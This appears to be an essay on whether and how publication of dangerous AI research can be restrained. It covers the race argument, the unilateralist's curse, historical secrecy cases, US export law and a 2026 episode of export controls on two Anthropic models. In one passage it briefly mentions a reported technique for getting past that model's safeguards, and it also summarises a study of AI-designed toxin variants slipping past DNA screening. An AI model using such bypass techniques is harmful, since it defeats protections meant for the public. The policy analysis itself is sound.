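Publication also affects how fast developers go. Bostrom thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short term, but he worried about the last stage of a race to build AI far more capable than people. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in compute and data, and more of them will be close to the lead. If the leader needs six months to make a finished system safe, it can take that time with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead a less careful developer would overtake it. The same applies to any safety measure that makes the system slower.

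Bostrom also saw advantages in a close race, above all a lower chance that a small group would monopolise the benefits. On balance, he expected the closer race to increase the risk of catastrophe, though he called his analysis preliminary. He recommended openness about safety methods in any case.

One answer to Bostrom is that secrecy gives developers more time for safety work only if it produces a long lead. American companies have hidden their main training methods since 2023, yet open-weight developers have stayed within months of them. Bostrom also conceded that early openness may do little harm if the information would spread before the final stage anyway. Developers could publish now and stop later, but if they can stop whenever they like, publishing now doesn't guarantee that they will share the benefits of advanced AI.

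*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) offers a more direct challenge, an economic model in which complete and immediate publication makes developers slow down. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. A loss of control at any laboratory ruins them all. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which reduces the danger of every later step.

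Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, while the laboratory bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. It accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, roughly the sum of the monthly risks, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is the number of laboratories, r their monthly discount rate on future gains, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier, and π the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a single rule for all three, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify the delay, because the industry as a whole bears all the danger and gets the prize whoever wins.

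| Three laboratories | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Complete publication has the same result as the single rule. If every finding reaches every laboratory at once, no laboratory can win the prize by working faster. Each laboratory's research also moves all three forward together, so each laboratory weighs the whole added danger against the benefit of arriving sooner, as under the single rule.

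The figures for racing are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the 50%, and chose κ so that the laboratories race at that speed. If the racing risk is set to 25% instead, the single rule still lowers it to 3.8%. The result also depends on safety researchers using the extra time well, because if they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the danger.

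Private research or delayed publication would undo the effect of publication, because a laboratory with unpublished findings can get ahead again. At Gan's value of κ, a six-month lead, the length of the embargo reported at DeepMind, would multiply a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.6. Gan mentions the problem of foreign access but does not model it. A foreign developer could read all the published research and add its own work without publishing any of it. The American laboratories would then be racing a rival but have no secrets of their own to keep them ahead. The model also leaves out criminals, who could read the same findings.

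Bostrom and Gan disagree largely because they have different kinds of openness in mind. Bostrom expected shared methods to bring in more competitors, while Gan keeps the number of competitors fixed and has them share everything. In the main version of Gan's model, adding a fourth laboratory raises the threshold for accepting delay from 8.3% to 10.6% as long as the race for the prize continues. So if companies publish enough to help a new competitor catch up but keep their best methods secret, they may race harder than they would under either complete secrecy or complete publication.

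## Why is restraint in publishing hard to sustain?

Researchers who hold the same dangerous result can disagree in good faith about whether publishing it would do more good than harm. Those who want to keep it secret are at a disadvantage because any one group that has the result can make it public.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If n groups have the result and each independently publishes it with probability p, the probability that it becomes public is

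1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each group independently has a 5% chance of publishing a result, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 40% with ten groups and 92% with fifty.

Restraint can fail even if no group is selfish or careless. In the paper's model, every group wants what is best for the world, but none knows the true value V of publishing. Each group estimates V with a random error, equally likely to be positive or negative, and publishes if its estimate is above zero. Suppose publication would do harm, with V = −1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Each group then has a 16% chance of overestimating V by enough to publish, and with five groups, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%. The average of the five estimates would almost certainly be below zero, but publication depends on the highest estimate. This resembles the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the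 highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Secrecy also becomes harder to maintain over time. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review for AI laboratories by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, advises caution because a group can release a withheld result later but cannot take back a publication. But this also means that a decision to withhold is never final. If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of publishing every year, the chance that at least one has published after five years is 92%, the same as if fifty groups had each made a single decision with a 5% chance of publishing. Groups may have good reasons to change their minds. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he confided in colleagues because he feared that Germany was working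 on a bomb.

### Groups that influence each other

The formula assumes that the groups decide independently, but researchers in one field read the same papers and hear the same warnings. Suppose the whole field is cautious about half of all dangerous results and relaxed about the other half, so that each group has a 1% chance of publishing a result of the first kind and a 9% chance of publishing one of the second. The average is still 5%, but the chance that at least one group publishes falls from 40% to 35% for ten groups and from 92% to 69% for fifty. Groups with a common outlook keep secrets better than the formula suggests, but they are also more likely to make the same mistake, which they will not correct by consulting each other.

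Groups also react to what they expect other groups to do. A laboratory that thinks a rival will publish next month gains little by waiting and may lose the credit for being first. Even if groups agree to keep quiet, one of them can undo the agreement by publishing. Bostrom and colleagues extend the unilateralist's curse to plans that need everyone's cooperation, which any one participant can spoil, just as one permanent member can veto a United Nations Security Council resolution.

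Their remedy is a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest three ways to do this:

- **Sharing evidence.** The groups can pool what they know and try to agree. This fails if they cannot identify each other, or if sharing the information is itself the danger.
- **Raising the bar.** Each group can demand a higher estimate before it acts, as a sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. In a version of the model where V is as likely to be positive as negative, the best threshold is 0.54 with two groups and 1 with four, instead of zero. A group has to guess how many others there are.
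- **Deferring.** The groups can follow a law, hold a vote or let one member decide, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". In the example with five groups, a majority vote would cut the chance of harmful publication from 58% to 3%.

Scientists have sometimes sustained restraint. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

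An obvious objection is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on that concession to argue that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. The original paper argues that people may remember the successes better, and that scholars used to be so deferential that a bias towards acting alone helped them. Science now rewards people for being original and first, so that bias may no longer help.

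*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another online reply, argues that people wrongly think the curse affects every kind of decision-maker. As the original paper also says, the curse need not affect those who allow for the chance that they are wrong. But to avoid it this way, they need a good estimate of how many other groups there are and how those groups will decide, and researchers with a secret seldom have one.

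### How often do others find the same thing?

A secret can also get out because somebody else makes the same discovery. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people made independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton later proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries that only one person makes are exceptions and need explaining.

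Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well, so he did not mean that every discovery is bound to come soon. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others worked on it and failed. If fewer groups work on a problem, it may go unsolved for a long time.

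Lists of coincidences also don't show how common they are. Clancy reviews attempts to measure this in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, but Clancy estimates from the answers that the risk for any one project was only about 2.5%. In structural biology, where scientists deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of the proteins had more than one team working on them independently. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing an abandoned idea each year, the idea has a 54% to 67% chance of still being unpublished after 20 years.

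Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people look for them. The most popular group of proteins in that database attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, an idea has only a 12% chance of staying unpublished for 20 years. Clancy concludes that others will probably find an idea if its importance is clear in advance, but may miss one whose importance becomes clear only later.

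Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reached a compatible result from more than 40 million journal articles. The number of independent discoverers varied far more between discoveries than Merton's statistical model predicted, with a long tail of discoveries that many people had made. They counted papers as a multiple discovery if the papers independently displaced the same older reference, but two papers can do that without containing the same idea.

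An AI developer has the strongest reason to hide a method that would save a lot of money, but rivals are probably looking for that method too. DeepSeek and Moonshot, for example, were both looking for a way to build reasoning models. An idea that nobody expects to work is easier to keep secret, but its discoverer may not realise it needs hiding.

### How much time does silence buy?

Suppose twenty groups would each find a result at a rate of 0.1 a year, and one of them finds it and says nothing. The other nineteen together find it at a rate of 1.9 a year, so the average delay is

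1 ÷ 1.9 = 0.53 years,

or just over six months. That is about as long as Cottier thought secrecy would have delayed a rival to GPT-3. The delay depends heavily on how many others are looking:

| Other groups | Average delay | Chance that it exceeds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 years | 82% |
| 19 | 6 months | 15% |
| 199 | 18 days | Practically none |

These figures assume that every group publishes what it finds. If each of the other nineteen published only one time in twenty, the average delay would be more than ten years. An agreement among all the groups would therefore cause a much longer delay than one group's silence, but it is much harder to keep. A criminal gang or hostile government that makes the discovery can also use it without publishing anything.

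Delaying publication helps only if somebody uses the time. In the earlier example of a method for finding software flaws, maintainers needed 50 days to protect most users. With nineteen other groups at work, there is a 77% chance that none of them publishes within that time, so maintainers who already had the method would probably have long enough. A six-month delay would help less with a cheaper training method, which gives defenders nothing specific to repair. In a war, a delay can help even if nobody can build a defence, because the enemy may run out of time.

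Hints that a method works shorten the delay before a rival finds it. If a hint makes each rival twice as likely to find the method in a given period, the average delay with nineteen rivals falls from about six months to three. A hint can be very small. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a secretary in New York opened another man's telegram by mistake in early 1939. It said "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET", and the physicist Leo Szilard concluded that a French laboratory was working on nuclear fission. The telegram cannot have referred to fission experiments, because the French had not yet started them, but they soon did.

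Staff who change jobs shorten the delay most for the secrets that would otherwise last longest. Suppose one person a year, on average, leaves the team for a rival and takes the idea along. If nineteen other groups are already looking for the method, the average time until another group has it falls from six months to four. If only two are looking, it falls from five years to ten months. Few groups are looking for AI methods that help only at very large scale, so departures matter more for those methods. Several people who wrote the GPT-3 paper of May 2020, for example, left OpenAI around the end of that year and founded a rival, Anthropic.

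### Nuclear fission

Szilard was a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany. As early as 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries show dangerous nuclear results only to each other. Weart reports that leading British physicists thought his ideas for a chain reaction unworkable and found scientific secrecy alien.

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, it would start a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep this work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter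 privately and publish nothing if uranium did release neutrons.

The letter promised a telegram if the Americans agreed on anything, but none came for weeks. Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy. The French group found the neutrons and published the result in March. Fermi and Szilard found them independently at almost the same time. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold back the Columbia papers. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

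On 31 March Szilard's side cabled a full proposal to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Participating laboratories would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, a laboratory in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

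Joliot-Curie refused to promise not to publish. He believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep such a promise. They needed to be first to get money to develop nuclear power, and they expected copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken American news report had also convinced them that the main result was already public. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, says that he apparently refused because of one letter in the *Physical Review*.

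The appeal carried less weight because of who made it. Szilard had only a three-month guest appointment at Columbia and was paying for his research with borrowed money, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history. To the French, the plan seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. The French also believed that laboratories everywhere were doing the same experiment, when only Columbia was. Overestimating the number of rivals leads a group to underestimate how much time it could gain by staying silent.

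The French group published its next paper on 22 April, estimating that each split released three to four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. The Columbia group had meanwhile released its own papers because it no longer saw any point in waiting.

The second attempt, the committee of 1940, worked much better. Fermi had found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. He lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded him to agree. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly decided that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Szilard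 also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper on making the element later called plutonium, which Weart calls the easiest route to a bomb.

In June two Berkeley physicists published a step towards plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was by then asking journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Smyth dates his proposal to April and Weart to about June, but within a few weeks of Breit's letters the committee controlled all American publication on fission. Participation was voluntary, and Breit promised authors eventual publication with the original date. According to the Nuclear Museum, the government's National Defense Research Committee, founded that June, soon blocked articles on uranium as well.

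Physicists' attitudes had changed because France was falling. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan, but that America was now "essentially on a war basis". Publication was also easy to control, because nearly all important American physics papers went through one journal. France, Britain and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when they went to war, so American physicists who withheld results had less reason to fear that a foreign rival would take the credit.

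Secrecy about fission research kept many details from Germany but worked less well against the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, guessed that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American bomb project, gave the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949.

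The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen working without government documents. In 1979 the government used the 1954 version of this law against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, over an article by Howard Morland. Morland, a freelance journalist, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public material and interviews. Bostrom and colleagues use the case as an example of the unilateralist's curse, because several governments had kept the secret and one magazine thought the public should have it.

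In March a federal judge forbade the magazine to publish the article. The injunction stopped its author for six months, but it could not stop others from reaching the same conclusion. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described much the same design. The government dropped its case the next day, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ever ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

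Even so, secrecy had kept the principle from the public for 28 years after American scientists discovered it in 1951. It worked poorly against governments with large weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France each built a hydrogen bomb during that time. Readers of the article still needed an ordinary atomic bomb to set off a hydrogen bomb, and uranium or plutonium to make the atomic bomb.

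### Cryptography

An encryption method needs no scarce material, and anyone with a computer can test it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key, even if others heard every message between them. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT invented RSA, a practical system for encrypting messages without first sharing a secret key. This worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the US government.

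In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private individual, warned the engineers' association IEEE that publishing cryptography research might violate weapons export rules. Researchers presented their papers anyway. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended voluntary review, in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication and could ignore its advice.

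The weakness of this arrangement became clear in 1989. Ralph Merkle, a researcher at Xerox, had designed two new encryption methods. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish his paper on them, and the company, which had large government contracts, agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers had given a copy to John Gilmore, a computer programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it online. A single reader with a copy could make the paper public even though Merkle, Xerox and the NSA had all held it back.

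Secrecy had lasted longer inside government and industry. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a system equivalent to RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT group reinvented it only about four years after Cocks. IBM's designers knew of a powerful code-breaking technique, *differential cryptanalysis*, by 1974 and kept quiet at the NSA's request. It stayed unpublished until about 1990, when Shamir and Eli Biham rediscovered it in Israel. Few people outside government knew enough to look for it in 1974, but by 1990 cryptography was an established academic field.

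Export rules were the government's remaining tool for restricting publication. In 1992 the State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that the US Constitution protects source code as speech and that the licensing rules violated that protection. Two of three appeal judges agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew their opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in early 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended in 2003 without a binding appellate ruling.

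The export rules were already failing to control source code. They allowed anyone to export a printed book, so in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, a popular American encryption program, and rebuilt it. The rules worked better on products. Throughout the 1990s, American companies sold versions of their software with weaker encryption abroad, including web browsers, because they had sales to protect and could not easily ignore the licensing office.

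The NSA's opponents had several advantages that Szilard's colleagues lacked. Most worked at universities, which rewarded them for publishing. They weren't at war with a common enemy, and many thought that strong encryption protected people from governments, including their own. Banks and software companies also wanted strong encryption. Foreign researchers such as Biham were outside American control, and the field kept growing.

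### The bird flu papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government had helped pay for both projects.

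In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not enforce this recommendation. The journals took it seriously but wanted the government to arrange for scientists with a legitimate need to receive the missing details. No such system was ready, and officials would have had to decide quickly which laboratories in dozens of countries deserved access.

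A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 favoured full publication, after a delay. Scientists who monitor bird flu wanted to know which mutations to watch for, and these were among the details that the board wanted to remove. In March the board examined revised manuscripts and changed its position, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government required Fouchier to obtain an export licence, which it granted in April. Both papers appeared in full by late June.

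The dispute had delayed publication by roughly half a year. The attempt at control came too late to make complete secrecy likely, because Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and editors and reviewers had the manuscripts. Two groups had also reached similar results independently, so suppressing one paper would have achieved little.

The scientists were more successful at restraining their own research. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a pause in such experiments, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. A few dozen people who knew each other and depended on the same funders could make an agreement like that and notice if somebody broke it. The work also needed secure laboratories, which few institutions had.

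### How AI research compares

No single comparison fits all AI methods, because a researcher can test some on a few chips, while the value of others becomes clear only in a frontier developer's training run.

| Condition | Fission, 1940 | Cryptography after 1976 | Bird flu, 2011–12 | AI, small-scale method | AI, large-scale method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to find it | Few | Many, and growing | Few | Very many | Few |
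| Common wartime loyalty | Growing | No | No | No | No |
| Scarce resource needed | Uranium | None | Secure laboratories | None | Chips |
| Who could stop a paper | Editors | Sometimes an employer | Editors, governments | Often nobody | Employer |
| Authors' reason to keep quiet | War | Weak | Fear of misuse | Weak | Profit |

Methods that work at small scale resemble cryptography, but with even fewer obstacles to publication. Researchers anywhere can test such a method, and their universities reward them for posting it. Breit had to persuade only a small number of editors in 1940, but AI researchers can post papers without an editor. An agreement to withhold such methods would need the support of thousands of people, most of whom don't know each other, and many would see no danger in making a language model train faster. Researchers also don't always recognize that a result is dangerous,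 as happened with the Berkeley physicists and plutonium.

Large-scale methods are more like fission. Few organisations can discover them, the chips they need are expensive, and employers decide what their staff may publish. But companies keep these methods secret mainly for profit, so each hides them from its competitors instead of joining a common agreement, and each benefits from hiring people who know the others' secrets. An AI researcher who changes employer takes knowledge to a rival, unlike a physicist who moved from Princeton to Columbia in 1940, when both laboratories were on the same side.

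AI companies also give away more hints than the physicists working on chain reactions did, because they have to show what their models can do in order to sell them. For example, competitors could tell from OpenAI's charts for o1-preview which approach to try.

Credit for being first is easier to protect than secrecy. Szilard's 1939 plan and Breit's committee both let authors establish when they had made a discovery without publishing it. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI laboratories store sensitive findings in private, dated archives, which would serve the same purpose. These arrangements remove one reason to publish, the fear of losing credit, but they do little for a student who needs a published paper to find a job. Szilard also wanted to pay young physicists extra, because they had not yet made their names. Protecting credit also does not satisfy somebody like Joliot-Curie, who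 thought that science should be open and expected others to publish anyway.

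## Can law or research rules restrict AI publication?

Since authors can post preprints without an editor's approval, anyone who wants to stop an AI paper has to target its authors, their employers or the materials that go with it. Developers, conferences and governments have had some success restricting data, trained models and online access to models, but hardly any restricting descriptions of new training methods. The most detailed plan to ban such descriptions is a draft treaty that no government has adopted.

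### What the field has tried

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million weights. It released the other three in May, August and November, ending with the full model, which has 1.5 billion weights. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explains that it feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and automate abuse on social media. It used those nine months to look for misuse and to study the model with outside partners.

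Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding the model. Connor Leahy decided not to release his version after talking to OpenAI. In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released theirs, which had as many weights as the full GPT-2. Leahy's restraint made no difference once another group chose to publish, as the unilateralist's curse predicts. OpenAI published the full model more than two months later, saying it had found minimal evidence of misuse and had learned about beneficial uses. The staged release had kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. It is hard to say how much harm this prevented, since GPT-2 may not have been good enough to be worth misusing.

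Staged release also fails if the unreleased part leaks. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days, and notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board decide who gets early access during a staged release. Testers the developer has chosen may keep quiet about unflattering results for fear of losing access. That worry was reasonable, given that Anthropic and OpenAI later sought control over what outside testers could publish.

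The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and campaign groups, published six voluntary recommendations in 2021. It said researchers should disclose more in their papers and routinely discuss possible consequences. It also said managers should consider consequences early in a project and praise staff who spot harmful ones, while conferences and journals should make consequences part of peer review and set up a separate review for risky papers.

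The Partnership also describes how good intentions can conflict. If a team withholds its training data for safety, a conference that requires data sharing may reject its paper. A talented young researcher may prefer an employer with no safety review, because publishing everything is better for their career. A company may call its secrecy responsible when it only wants to protect its intellectual property.

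The NeurIPS conference has power over authors because they want it to accept their papers. In 2020 it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. A year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. In the 2025 version, authors must say whether they have safeguarded any data or models with a high risk of misuse. The organisers reject papers that lack the checklist, but authors may answer "no" if they explain why. Reviewers can also refer a paper for a separate ethics review.

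The checklist requires much less for methods. Authors should mention a direct path to harm, but under the guidelines, a paper on a general algorithm for training neural networks need not mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster. This sensibly avoids thousands of empty warnings, but it exempts the kind of paper that brings every dangerous capability a little closer. Studies of the 2020 statements have mostly analysed what authors wrote, which doesn't show whether anyone withheld or changed a result. Rejecting a paper also doesn't remove its preprint.

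### Publishing the idea and locking up the files

Companies that make synthetic DNA use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Protein-design programs can rewrite a toxin's sequence in ways intended to preserve its shape. A team led by Microsoft researchers tested whether the screening software would detect these rewritten sequences. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the team generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and that the software did not catch them consistently. The team made none of the proteins, so it doesn't know how many would have worked.

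The team told the screening developers before it told the public. Together they wrote and installed a repair, which still misses a small fraction of the variants. *Science* then published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in October 2025. The team could warn the developers first because it knew who they were. Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call DNA synthesis a choke point because it turns a digital design into something physical.

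Anyone can read the paper, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds the sensitive data and code. It sorts them into tiers by how dangerous they are. Researchers who want access must give their identity, employer and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Those it approves sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The arrangement allows restrictions to be lifted later and provides for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. The authors set this up before they published. In the bird flu dispute, the journals had wanted something similar, but no such system was ready.

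The arrangement suits data because the paper is useful without the files. A reader learns that design programs can disguise a toxin, but not which variants pass which company's screening software. Finding that out takes skill and access to the software. The people with a good reason to want the files are also few enough for a committee to check.

Withholding details or vetting users would be harder for a new optimiser than for the protein study. The idea may fit in one line of mathematics, so leaving it out would leave nothing to publish. Everyone who trains a model is a legitimate user, and a committee can't vet them all. Anyone it approved could also pass the idea on in conversation. Even the protein study's restrictions only slow a determined person down, because the design programs are public.

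### What American law leaves alone

American courts presume that an order forbidding publication is unconstitutional. To get one on security grounds, the government has to show something close to immediate and grave harm. The *Progressive* and *Bernstein* cases both ended without a binding appellate ruling, so nobody knows exactly how the courts would treat a dangerous AI paper. The government would have a weak case against publication of a general training method, since any harm would depend on what many other people do later.

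Export law might seem a better tool, because it can treat information as a product. The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs, require licences for some technology. Telling a foreign national about it inside the United States can count as a *deemed export* to that person's home country. But the rules contain two large exclusions:

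- **Published information.** The rules do not cover unclassified technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without restricting further distribution. Posting it on a website is enough.
- **Fundamental research.** They do not cover research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or security reasons.

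Export law restricts secret research more than research that can be published. A professor who is free to publish a new optimiser can discuss it with a foreign student before publication without a licence. A company that keeps the same optimiser secret would need a licence to share it abroad if the government put such methods on its control list.

The government can narrow these exclusions. Since 2020 it has required licences for certain files that a machine can use to make a gun, even if somebody has posted them online. But this requirement covers files that are ready to feed into the machine, not written explanations of how guns work.

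The Biden administration took a similar approach to AI. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models, so a developer could have avoided it by publishing the weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before companies had to comply, so it never restricted anyone in practice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says BIS rescinded the rule, while the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a policy of not enforcing it.

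### The order against Fable and Mythos

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The order expressly bars its use to require a licence for developing or publishing models.

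Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that the two are the same underlying model, and that Mythos runs without some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone.

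The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the letter gave no details that would let anyone judge its account. The company also says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law.

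The legal question was whether someone who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Mayer Brown points to BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. The government's best argument is that access makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed-export rule still doesn't cover finished programs. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although it relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Under the existing rules, the critics seem to have the better case.

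A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June the department exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was unclear what the company had changed.

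The directive took effect within hours because Anthropic ran the models and could switch them off. Anthropic could not have switched off copies of the weights that people had downloaded. The directive applied to two named models and did not forbid anyone to publish papers, including papers on how Anthropic had trained the models or how to get around their safeguards. It could still have affected research indirectly, because it cut Anthropic's foreign staff off from the models they worked on.

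At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It got approval for a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group, but people who worry more about AI risks have similar complaints about the process. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, thought the administration had done no preparatory work and called its approvals "opaque, almost vibes-based".

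The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article, could not say in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered. To make such reviews compulsory, the administration would need a basis in existing law or a new act of Congress, as Just Security points out. By all accounts the framework concerns the release of finished models, so a student with a new optimiser would have no model to submit.

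### Europe and China

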